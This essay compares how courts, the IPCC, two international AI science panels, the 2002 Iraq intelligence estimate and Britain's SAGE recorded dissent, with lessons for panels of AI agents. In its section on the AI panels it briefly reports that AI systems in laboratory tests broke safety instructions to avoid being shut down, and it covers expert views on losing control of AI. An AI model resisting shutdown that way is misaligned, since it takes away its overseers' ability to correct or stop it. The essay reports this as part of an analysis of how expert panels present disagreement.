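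The court had already published disagreements when it had little choice. Its judges sit in two groups of eight, so a group's vote can tie. When one group split 4–4 in 1966 over a case brought by the magazine *Der Spiegel*, the court set out the reasoning of both sides.

Grimm, who served on the court from 1987 to 1999, thinks that judges in most European countries that allow dissents write them less often than American judges do. He gives no figure for Germany, and counting dissents would understate the disagreement there. Two judges dissented from the court's first abortion ruling, in 1975, so Grimm had assumed that the vote was 6–2. When he joined the court and read the files, he found that it was 5–3, because a third judge had voted against the ruling but chosen not to write a dissent.

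The court sometimes discloses its votes, but Grimm could find no principle for when it does so. In some cases, outvoted judges offered not to write a dissent if the court published the vote count.

Dissents are rare partly because of how the judges deliberate. They start from a long memo by one of them and look for a unanimous decision, "although not at any cost". Many change their minds during the discussion, and a judge who has won some concessions has less reason to dissent. A judge who still wants to dissent must say so when the deliberation ends, and then has three weeks to write the opinion. The court can reopen the discussion after reading the dissent but rarely does. American dissenters have a better chance of affecting the result because their drafts circulate while colleagues can still switch sides.

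Grimm thinks dissents have more influence in the long run, especially when the majority relied on a prediction and events proved the minority right. He also reports that the feared loss of authority never happened. People occasionally attack a ruling because the judges disagreed, but he thinks public trust in the court has not suffered. He does not claim that dissents have increased it. This is one former judge's impression, and we can't infer from it how people would have reacted to the same rulings without the dissents.

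### Does a split vote lower acceptance?

An AI agent has no career to protect, so that argument for secrecy is weak for AI panels. The argument about authority is more relevant, because a company may fear that customers will reject a divided answer. Researchers have tested this fear for courts by giving randomly chosen groups of people different versions of the same ruling.

In *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (2011), Salamone presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with US Supreme Court rulings on same-sex unions, employee privacy and contract disputes. Participants learned that the vote was unanimous, 8–1 or 5–4, except for a comparison group that learned nothing about it. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) reports that the vote made no difference on the most heated issue, same-sex unions. On employee privacy, people who disagreed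 with the ruling were more willing to accept it if the justices had split. On contract disputes, they were more willing to accept a ruling that was unanimous or had a large majority. The vote made little difference to acceptance among people who agreed with a ruling.

Bentsen ran a similar experiment in late 2016 with 1,085 members of a representative Norwegian survey panel. They read about three fictitious rulings and were told that the five justices had been unanimous, told that they had split 3–2, or told nothing about the vote. The last two columns show the percentage-point change in the probability of accepting the ruling, compared with the group told nothing.

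| Issue | Public opinion beforehand | Unanimous | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should children stay if the state deports their parents? | 39% yes, 44% no | +5 | +9 |
| May employers read messages on work phones? | 21% yes, 72% no | less than +2 | +4 |
| Must neighbours try mediation before going to court? | 91% yes, 5% no | +5 | about +4 |

Only the nine-point increase was statistically significant, and it did not depend on whether people had favoured the outcome beforehand. Bentsen suggests that a 3–2 vote makes the process look fairer because it shows that the court heard both sides. But participants rated only how acceptable each ruling was, not how fair the process had been, so the study did not test this explanation.

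The result is also weaker than it looks. Its comparison group was not told the vote, but a court deciding whether to publish a dissent would want to compare a split ruling with an apparently unanimous one. The difference between those two was only about four points, which could be due to chance. Bentsen also made six comparisons. If they were independent and the vote had no effect, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% test would still be about one in four. It is safer to conclude that the 3–2 vote did no detectable harm. People's views of the outcome mattered far more, since in the group not told the vote, opponents were 53 to 68 points less likely than supporters to accept a ruling.

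### Why the results differ

Some of the variation probably comes from the issues. Most people lack firm views about contract disputes, so they may defer to a unanimous court. On issues people care about more, the losing side may look for signs that a judge argued its case. On the most heated issues, opinions may be too fixed for the vote to matter. The Norwegian deportation case seems to break this pattern, because it was the most contested ruling and the one where the vote mattered. Bentsen suggests that an evenly divided public may expect its judges to be divided too, or that the issue may have been less heated in Norway than same-sex marriage is in the United States. If the second explanation is right, the case resembles Salamone's privacy case, where a split also helped, though only among opponents. Three issues in each country are too few to choose between these explanations.

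Audiences also differ in what they take a split to mean. An independent board ranks candidates for Norway's Supreme Court, and the government has followed its ranking, so few Norwegians would assume that a 3–2 vote followed party lines. Americans have more reason to suspect this of their own Supreme Court. *Beyond the myth of legality* reports experiments in Norway and Portugal in which people were less willing to accept a decision when it was presented as partisan, but not when it was presented as serving policy goals. This suggests that a split does more damage when it looks partisan. However, Bentsen describes an earlier American experiment by James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence about a disputed presidential election. Telling people that the justices had divided along party lines had little effect on whether they accepted the ruling.

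The American studies also disagree with one another. James Zink, James Spriggs and John Scott showed people mock newspaper articles and found that unanimity increased support on every issue they tested, even among opponents of the ruling. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) reports three experiments based on real Supreme Court rulings and, as its title suggests, is more sceptical about how much unanimity can help the Court's legitimacy. Some of the difference between countries may also come from the survey questions. American researchers usually ask whether a ruling should be final or whether people should try to change it. Bentsen thought Norwegians would see few ways to challenge their Supreme Court, so asked only whether the decision was acceptable.

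Outside an experiment, most people learn about rulings from the news. Salamone found that dissent made newspaper coverage of a Supreme Court decision more likely, and that narrower majorities attracted more critical coverage. News coverage of a split could therefore reduce support even if the vote alone does not. Bentsen's participants also saw only the vote count, not the two dissenting judges' reasons, so the experiment cannot show how a well-argued dissent would affect them.

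Even if disclosing a split vote reliably increased acceptance, that would be a doubtful benefit for an AI panel. A citizen who thinks a court's ruling is wrong can still reasonably accept it because the process was fair, but the claims manager needs to know whether the pipe leaked slowly. If seeing a 3–2 split made the manager more willing to pay without checking the plumber's report, disclosing it would be counterproductive.

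## Disagreement in the reports of the climate panel and the new AI panels

A court's vote binds the parties whether or not the majority was right, while a scientific panel only advises. Readers of its reports still have to decide how high to build a sea wall or whether to regulate a technology. If a report makes the science look more settled than it is, they may build the wall too low. The best-known such panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), issues consensus statements but also has rules for recording views that differ from the consensus.

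The IPCC is a United Nations body, founded in 1988, with 195 member governments. Scientists assess the published literature for it, and it does no research of its own. Their assessment fills three long volumes, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and the ways to limit it. Each volume has a Summary for Policymakers, which the governments approve line by line.

### What the rules require

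Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), lead authors should, while drafting, identify competing views that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. They must also record views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus but that are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". If significant scientific differences remain, each chapter's review editors, who did not write it, must make sure that an annex describes them.

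An outvoted author has fewer rights than an outvoted justice. The author team decides whether a minority view is valid, and the person who holds it has no right to write or sign the account of it. Outside experts can comment on the drafts, and the authors must answer every comment by accepting it or explaining why they rejected it. The IPCC later publishes the comments and replies, according to its workshop briefing *Background material* (2026). The duty to answer applies to the scientists but not to the ministers who use their report.

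The authors' duty to record minority views applies to the report as a whole. They can meet it by recording a view in one chapter of a volume of more than 2,000 pages, even if the summary that ministers read omits it.

The IPCC (2013) has a separate principle for disagreements between governments. Governments must do their best to reach consensus when they approve a report. If they fail, they explain their differing views, and on request the panel records scientific differences in the document itself and differences over policy or procedure in the record of the meeting. Governments have almost always reached consensus, so they rarely need the rule.

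Sometimes the scientists agree that a passage in a published report is wrong but cannot agree on a correction, even after an independent committee has proposed one. The chair then signs and publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the matter has to wait for a later assessment.

These rules are still in force. The governments last changed the principles in 2013 (IPCC, 2026). They discussed a new review in March 2026 but put it off.

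### Names, numbers and the power to block

At the same March meeting, in Bangkok, the governments argued over how much of their disagreement to record. They had to approve the records of three earlier sessions, which did not name the speakers. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that France complained that without names it was hard to understand what had happened. Panama wanted country names and the number of speakers. Saudi Arabia opposed counting supporters because every member's view has equal weight, and India argued that numbers do not matter in a body that works by consensus. The governments could not agree on this either, and postponed the decision.

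India is right that a count can't change the outcome if a single objection can block a decision. But a government preparing for the next meeting would still want to know whether it has to win over two countries or eighty.

The dispute over when to publish the IPCC's next three volumes shows that a few objections can cause long delays. One group of countries wants all three published before a UN review of climate action ends in late 2028. Others, most vocally India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want the volumes on the effects of climate change and on limiting it published later, partly to give developing countries more time to review the drafts. The October meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a decision, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the volumes would be ready in time only if governments chose a timeline before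 the end of 2026. On 4 December, governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timeline to March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

A member of a body that decides by consensus can block a decision, which is a stronger power than the right to dissent. An outvoted judge can write an opinion but can't stop the court from deciding the case, whereas an IPCC government that disagrees can delay the decision for everyone. The IPCC's principles make an exception for procedural questions, which the panel can settle by vote under the regulations of the World Meteorological Organization. Saudi Arabia has asked the IPCC to require consensus on those as well. Telling a panel of AI agents to talk until they all agree gives each agent the same power to block, although agents are more likely to give way than to use it.

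### How the authors rate a finding

IPCC authors use a common scale to tell readers how sure they are of each finding. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the current version in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

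If the authors can estimate a probability, they have a second scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. What they may publish depends on the first two judgements:

| Evidence and agreement | What the authors publish |
|---|---|
| Robust evidence and high agreement | A confidence level or a probability |
| Only one of the two | A confidence level or a probability if possible, otherwise just the two ratings |
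| Limited evidence and low agreement | Just the two ratings |

Climate sensitivity is a good example. It is the eventual warming that would follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. In simplified form, the authors of the 2021 report rated it like this:

1. They gathered several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Independent lines of good evidence count as robust.
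2. They asked how well the results agreed. The 2013 report had given a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C but no best estimate, because the different lines of evidence pointed to different values. By 2021 they agreed much better.
3. They could therefore state probabilities. The IPCC gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5–4°C and a very likely range of 2–5°C.
4. They rated their confidence in the ends of these ranges. It was high for all of them except the 5°C limit, which got medium confidence because the authors could not rule out higher values.
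5. They explained their reasoning in the chapter, in what the guidance calls a "traceable account".

Readers learn that the true value has up to a one-in-three chance of lying outside 2.5–4°C and that the scientists are least sure about the upper end, which is far more useful than reading that "some experts disagree".

A confidence level alone is less informative because it combines the judgements of evidence and agreement. A finding can get medium confidence because a handful of studies all agree, or because many good studies conflict. More research might settle the first case, but in the second a reader would want to know why the studies conflict.

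The scale measures agreement in the scientific literature, not among the authors. A team that split 6–5 over a rating could publish the same words as a unanimous team. Mastrandrea and colleagues knew that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggested that members write down their own assessments before the discussion starts, but they did not suggest publishing them. An AI panel could publish each agent's first answer with almost no extra work, since the program that runs the panel can save those answers.

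The wording can also confuse people outside the field. O'Reilly describes it as highly specialised in *Uncertainty*, and according to the guidance, readers may interpret the probability terms differently depending on how serious the outcome seems. Tracing a rating back to its reasons can be difficult too. Mastrandrea has since worked on this problem with Miersch, Lamb and colleagues. Their 2026 paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, proposes using systematic reviews of the evidence to support the ratings.

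### Sea level in 2007 and 2021

The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica were a hard case for the IPCC. A warmer climate melts ice at the surface and may also make the ice sheets slide into the sea faster. In 2007 scientists could model the melting fairly well but could not yet model rapid changes in the flow, and they disagreed about how much those changes might add to sea level.

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 0.18–0.59 m by the 2090s, depending on emissions. The table of projections labelled this range as excluding rapid future changes in ice flow. The summary's text added that the upper end could be 0.1–0.2 m higher if the flow sped up in step with rising temperatures. It also stated that still larger values could not be excluded, and that too little was known to give an upper bound.

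The 2013 report went further, giving a likely range of 0.52–0.98 m by 2100 for high emissions and warning that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre. The 2021 report added that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100, or 5 m by 2150, could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. Because confidence in these figures was low, the summary's sea-level graph shows this possibility as a dashed line, well above the shaded likely range.

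| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main range for the highest emissions | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
| High-end figure for poorly understood ice processes | An extra 0.1–0.2 m, with no upper bound | Approaching 2 m, low confidence |
| Where it appears in the summary | In the text | In the text and the main sea-level graph |

(The two reports use different emissions scenarios and starting dates, so the ranges are only roughly comparable.)

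In 2007, an engineer designing a sea wall to last until 2100 might have read only the table, found no number above 0.59 m, and mistaken that for the worst case. A colleague who read the text would have learned that the panel could not give a worst case, but would have had little idea what to design for. With the 2021 summary, the engineer could build for a rise of 1 m and leave room to raise the wall if the sea started heading towards 2 m. But the summary does not give the probability of a 2 m rise, so the engineer can't calculate how much that extra room is worth.

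Like a minority report, the 2-metre figure shows the decision-maker a serious possibility outside the main conclusion. It isn't a minority report, because the authors accepted as a group that they could not rule it out.

Research on ice sheets advanced a great deal in those fourteen years, which explains part of the change. The guidance had changed too. In 2010 Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to report unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, but told them to present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern and to explain carefully why they included them. Without that limit, a summary could fill up with remote possibilities, making it hard for readers to pick out the ones that matter.

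### Should experts aim for consensus?

The 2007 sea-level range soon became the main example in a wider argument about consensus. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues accepted that consensus had helped make climate science credible. But they argued that seeking agreement focuses attention on the expected outcomes, so policymakers remember the numbers for those outcomes and overlook more extreme possibilities. They wanted the IPCC to examine these possibilities, and the scientific disagreements behind them, much more fully.

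The 2007 report disclosed in its summary what the range left out. The dispute is about whether a caveat in the text is enough when the number in the table is much easier to quote.

*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher John Beatty, is about a group of American geneticists who advised in the 1950s on how much radiation the public could acceptably receive. They differed widely over the genetic harm it would do, but they hid this by recommending a single limit. Beatty traces this partly to their concern for their credibility and authority as experts. A member could accept the limit as the group's position without personally believing it was right.

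Beatty and Alfred Moore later argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that such fears are misplaced, because a panel's authority comes from the quality of its deliberation rather than from unanimity. A minority that the others cannot simply dismiss forces the majority to defend its view, so the presence of such a minority is a reason to trust the result. Beatty and Moore propose that panels aim for "deliberative acceptance", in which the dissenters agree to let the majority's conclusion stand as the group's position and the panel openly reports that they still disagree. The dissenters can also confirm that the majority listened to their objections, which a unanimous text could not tell readers.

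This depends on dissenters complaining if they don't get a fair hearing. It is reasonable to assume that senior scientists would, but doubtful that AI agents would, because they give way so readily.

Supporters of a single text reply that governments cannot negotiate a treaty from a hundred opinions, because each minister would quote the one that suited them. They also worry that people will exploit dissent. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how the tobacco industry and, later, opponents of climate policy used a few scientists to make well-established findings look uncertain.

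The risk that climate sceptics will exploit published dissent is real, but it is a poor reason to leave out dissent in general. In 2007 many of the scientists who objected to the sea-level range thought it was too low. Suppressing their view to avoid helping sceptics would have hidden a warning that seas could rise further than the range suggested.

The 2021 report suggests a compromise in which the panel issues one agreed text that describes the disagreement. The text has to make clear how much support each position has. Otherwise readers may give a fringe view the same weight as a mainstream one, a problem researchers have studied in experiments on false balance.

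### Two new panels on AI

Governments have recently set up two bodies to assess the science of AI. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which the UK commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

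According to a notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree, and present the debate objectively. The people who work on it should try to reach a consensus, but the report can note dissenting views if differences remain. This provision for dissent is weaker than the IPCC's rule, which requires authors to record a valid minority view.

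The UN General Assembly established the second body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. Bengio co-chairs this one too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. In its first report, published in July, the panel (2026) claims "a broad consensus among its members" but does not expect any member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" should presumably read "unanimous".

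Both bodies had to address whether people could lose control of advanced AI systems. The first full International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, found broad agreement that systems at the time were not capable enough to pose this risk. It then described three opinions about the following several years. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought the probability was modest but the consequences serious enough to deserve attention.

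A minister could learn from this that the question was open and what the main positions were. But "some experts" might mean two people or half the field.

The UN panel's executive summary, covering the same subject, warns that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not mention that experts disagree about how likely such outcomes are. A member who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both accept the word "may", just as judges in Luxembourg can agree on a phrase that they interpret differently.

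The UN report is preliminary, and the panel plans to follow it with thematic briefs, which could set out the disagreements more fully. The same person helped lead both reports, so where they agree, the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

The UN panel's disclaimer doesn't show where its members disagree. Suppose the report makes 100 claims and each of the 40 members rejects five, for 200 rejections in all. If the rejections are spread evenly, two members reject each claim. If they all fall on the same ten claims, half the panel rejects each of those ten. The disclaimer would be accurate in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, readers would need a list of the most disputed claims with the number of members who reject each one. The panel could publish that list without naming anybody.

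## How disagreement reached the decision-maker: the 2002 Iraq estimate and British pandemic advice

When American intelligence agencies write a joint report, an agency that rejects a claim in it can attach an objection under its own name. Readers can then see which claims are disputed and by whom, which the UN panel's disclaimer does not show. The best-known test of this practice came in October 2002, when the agencies assessed Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons shortly before Congress voted on whether to authorise war.

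### How an agency enters an alternative view

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgement that the US agencies issue on a security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual procedure:

1. A member of Congress, a military commander or an official in the executive branch asks for an estimate.
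2. A national intelligence officer, who works for the council that manages the estimates, sets out the questions and oversees a draft.
3. Experts at each agency comment on the draft, and the agencies' representatives meet to agree on the wording.
4. A representative who disagrees with a passage tries to persuade the others. If that fails, the agency can write a dissenting footnote.
5. Outside experts usually review the text. The heads of the agencies then approve it at a meeting led by the Director of Central Intelligence, who in 2002 was George Tenet.

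The agencies do not decide by majority vote. Sherman Kent, who ran the board responsible for the estimates from 1952 to 1967, explained that an estimate belonged to the director. The other agency chiefs could dissent in footnotes but could not outvote him, so in principle the main text could state a view that most of them rejected.

An estimate typically takes three to six months. The 2002 Iraq estimate took about three weeks, because senators asked for it in September and wanted it before the vote. The agencies' analysts discussed the draft in one all-day meeting, and no outside experts reviewed it. The council's vice chairman told the committee that nobody held different views, so outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus".

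According to the committee's chapter *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a State Department analyst disagreed with a claim in the estimate about Iraqi drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote on the subject. He said this was probably due to the speed of the process.

### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. The estimate's main text called the tubes, along with Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and machine tools, compelling evidence that the country was restarting its nuclear weapons programme.

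The Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. It still agreed that Iraq was restarting the programme, so its position was a kind of concurrence.

The State Department's intelligence bureau went further. It considered the tubes poorly suited to centrifuges and thought Iraq most likely wanted them for artillery rockets. It also found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing an "integrated and comprehensive" effort to get nuclear weapons, although it saw signs of a limited one.

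| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq restarting its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | yes | yes |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | yes | yes |
| Energy Department | probably not | yes |
| State Department bureau | probably not | no compelling case |

Two more agencies, which specialise in intercepted communications and satellite images, sided with the CIA on the tubes. That made the split 4–2, and the estimate referred to the majority as "most agencies". But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that these two agencies collect intelligence and do not analyse evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that do were split 2–2.

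Even that count is misleading, because the two dissents were not independent. The State Department bureau had relied on the Energy Department's technical experts. It would have been more useful to know that the government's own nuclear specialists thought the tubes were wrong for the job. After the invasion, American inspectors concluded that Iraq's nuclear programme had been dormant for more than a decade and that Iraq had used the tubes only for artillery.

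### One dissent in four versions

The full estimate ran to 92 pages, and few people read all of it. Most readers relied on one of three shorter texts.

| Version | Intended readers | How it presented the dissent on the tubes |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | Officials and members of Congress with access to secret papers | Named both agencies and gave their reasons at length |
| Key judgments, about five pages | The same | Gave the Energy Department's view in brackets and referred readers to the State Department's view at the end |
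| President's summary, one page | George W. Bush | Named both agencies in one sentence |
| White paper | The public | Attributed the view to "some" specialists |

John McLaughlin, then the CIA's deputy director, estimated in Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate* that the full text contained at least ten pages of dissent, including three from the Energy Department on the tubes. Much of the State Department bureau's argument was in a separate text box, far from the passage it disputed.

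The president's summary included the dissent but left out the reasons for it. Waas (2006), in *What Bush Was Told About Iraq*, reported that it gave the view of "most agencies" and then added that the State and Energy departments thought the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. The White House refused to release the document, so Waas relied on records and unnamed officials. According to his account, Bush read the page in front of Tenet, who had handed it to him. Less than a week later, Bush said in a speech that Iraq had tried to buy tubes needed for centrifuges, and did not mention the disagreement. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, later told reporters that nobody had passed on any such doubts to him.

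If Waas is right, the dissent reached the president with the dissenters' names attached. But the sentence he quotes gives no reasons for their view and doesn't mention that one of the two agencies had the nuclear experts. No rule required Bush to explain why he sided with the majority. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, whose department included one of the dissenting agencies, acknowledged the debate over the tubes when he addressed the United Nations in February 2003.

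### How the public version lost the names

The CIA published the white paper a week before Congress was due to vote. Its readers learned that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that "some" thought they were probably for conventional weapons. They could not tell that the nuclear experts were among the "some", or that the four analytic agencies had split evenly.

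The Air Force had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. In a footnote to the classified text, it argued that Iraq's new drone was so small that its main purpose was probably reconnaissance. The white paper omitted both the Air Force's name and this explanation, and stated only that "most analysts" believed the drone was probably meant to deliver biological weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that, on both the tubes and the drones, the white paper left out the names of the agencies with the most expertise.

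Officials told the committee that they do not reveal disagreements between agencies in public papers, because a foreign government could learn from them which cover story would sound plausible. That may be a good rule in general, but it is a weak defence of this paper. Iraq could already read in it that some American specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so withholding the names of the agencies that held this view protected very little.

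The editors also removed signs of doubt unrelated to dissent. They deleted "we judge" and "we assess" from several findings, which turned opinions into statements of fact, and cut the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, officials told the committee's staff that the editors had removed "we" "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would present the whole government's view. But the committee found a 1998 white paper that used "we" only once and still conveyed uncertainty with words such as "apparently" and "probably".

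Somebody also added the phrase "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence about Iraq's ability to deliver biological weapons. Neither Tenet nor the official who had overseen the estimate could say who had added it.

Not all of the changes made Iraq look more dangerous, although Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said they did. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that the public version left out some alarming claims, including one that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents. But its comparison supports the broader criticism, since the public version also lacked a box showing how confident the agencies were in their main judgements.

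The white paper began as a separate document, which officials commissioned in May 2002, months before senators asked for the estimate. McLaughlin recalled that staff later returned to the draft and attached part of the estimate at the last minute. He denied any intention to mislead. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, notes that a draft existed by July and argues that the government was building its public case before the intelligence was ready. Comparing the texts cannot settle what the editors intended, but the effect on a reader in October 2002 was the same either way.

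The public saw the key judgments and the State Department's dissent on the tubes in July 2003, after the invasion. Almost a year later, the CIA released a copy of the whole estimate in which only 14 of 93 pages had any text, according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004).

### Would more readers have changed the vote?

Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room. Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, gives two counts of how many senators did. Congressional aides responsible for the document told The Washington Post that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. In a 2007 survey by The Hill, 22 senators said they had read the full report. Jackson suspects the second number is too high, because by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read it.

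Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee in 2002, read the estimate and voted against the war. He said he found it "pocked with dissent" and urged his colleagues to read it too. His example is poor evidence of how other senators would have reacted, because he was one of the senators who had asked for the estimate, and people who choose to read a 92-page document may be more sceptical to begin with.

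Jackson doubts that more readers would have made much difference. Most agencies agreed with the main conclusions, and even the State Department bureau thought Iraq was making some effort to acquire nuclear capabilities. The five-page summary also included the Energy Department's objection and the State Department's alternative view, so a senator could learn that the agencies disagreed about the nuclear programme without reading the full text. McLaughlin noticed that some members who said they had read the estimate gave speeches that sounded more certain than its text.

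The Senate approved the war resolution by 77 votes to 23, and 28 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat it. Wider reading of the estimate might have made the debate better informed, but it seems unlikely to have changed that many votes.

### The errors that nobody disputed

The agencies dissented mostly on the nuclear programme and the drones, and largely agreed about chemical and biological weapons. The estimate's first key judgement stated without qualification that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". According to the estimate, Iraq had probably stockpiled 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and its biological weapons programme was mostly larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors found no such stockpiles after the invasion.

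The agreement was weak evidence because the agencies relied on much of the same information. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, told Frontline that the CIA lost its best source of information when UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Later reports repeated older ones that nobody had rechecked. The biological case depended heavily on a defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile weapons laboratories. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, recalled that the Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated more than 100 reports of what Curveball said. Curveball was the only source for the laboratories, which Drumheller found impossible to believe.

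An analyst who read all of those reports was still reading one man's account. A minority report can include a warning about an error only if at least one member of the group has noticed it.

Recording dissent can even make a mistaken conclusion look more reliable if nobody disputed it. A careful reader of the Iraq estimate would have seen pages of argument about the nuclear programme and almost none about chemical weapons, and might have concluded that the chemical findings were well supported. The phrase "we have little specific information", which the white paper's editors deleted, would have been a better warning, because it described the evidence itself even though nobody disagreed with the conclusion.

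More time would probably not have solved this problem. Several analysts told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a slower process would have improved the wording but left their main conclusions the same. The committee agreed that haste had not caused the estimate's fundamental flaws.

### SAGE and the single scientific view

During the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers received much of their scientific advice in a format that had no place for dissenting footnotes. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. After each meeting, officials wrote the minutes as a consensus statement, and the two chairs approved them.

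The format came from a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic that recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". The Government Office for Science, which provided SAGE's secretariat, defended the format in its closing submissions to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. It argued that reaching a consensus "does not require the suppression of dissent", because the scientists challenged one another's work before agreeing on a statement.

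Its example was the R number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Several teams estimated R separately. If one team's figure was far from the rest, the others tried to find out why, and often found that the team had used different data or assumptions. If the figure still seemed sound, the group took it into account when deciding how much confidence to express in the result.

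This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about a number, since a wider range or a lower confidence rating can reflect an outlying estimate. It works less well when a scientist thinks the group has asked the wrong question or overlooked an option. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on SAGE's modelling group, complained to the inquiry that giving ministers a single view left them with too few options and pushed policy in one direction.

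The office's other main argument was about speed. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from a SAGE meeting to one with ministers. Longer minutes would have taken more time to write, and busy ministers would have been no more likely to read them.

### The inquiry's findings

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the inquiry, found in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) that SAGE's minutes left out minority and dissenting opinions, some of which could have been significant. People who relied on the minutes could have assumed that all the experts agreed.

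The Government Office for Science was mainly defending the discussion, in which scientists apparently felt free to disagree. Hallett criticised the written record that came out of it, so her criticism contradicts the office less directly than it seems to.

Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but told the inquiry that ministers could still learn the range of opinion from his and Vallance's briefings to the prime minister and from the officials whom government departments sent to observe SAGE's meetings. Hallett replied that the briefings helped only people who were there or who received a note of what was said. The observers could in theory have challenged the minutes, but it was unclear whether they felt able to.

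Some minutes also included confidence ratings similar to the IPCC's. In September 2020, for example, SAGE reported with high confidence that the epidemic had spread beyond local hotspots. Hallett found that SAGE used these ratings only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have used them more thoroughly from the start.

Even so, Hallett concluded that the consensus approach was effective on balance. She quoted Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, who thought that a prime minister faced with several expert opinions would ask which expert to listen to. The decision would then rest on one expert's view instead of a view that many scientists had tested. Vallance's diary lends this some support. He wrote in June 2020 that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, found the difference between relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", so Johnson would have struggled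 to choose between two epidemiological models on their merits.

But Johnson looked for other opinions despite the consensus statements. In September 2020, he met scientists who disagreed with the official advice, along with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The minutes left out minority views, so Johnson could not learn from them whether anyone on SAGE shared his visitors' doubts, or how other members had answered those doubts.

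Hallett wants future minutes to record how confident the group is, the causes of any uncertainty and a range of options for ministers. She did not ask for a full record of disagreement, because writing down "every variant of opinion" would take too long in a crisis. That is reasonable, but a short note on a serious minority view would not take long. When members of Scotland's advisory group could not agree, the group said so in its advice, and its Welsh counterpart did the same.

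A note of this kind would not have helped with a gap that the whole group shared. John Edmunds, another SAGE modeller, told the inquiry that the modellers were slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. The choice of members may have made shared gaps more likely. Vallance acknowledged that the organisers tended to invite experts they already knew, and one modeller complained that teams from two London universities dominated the modelling group.

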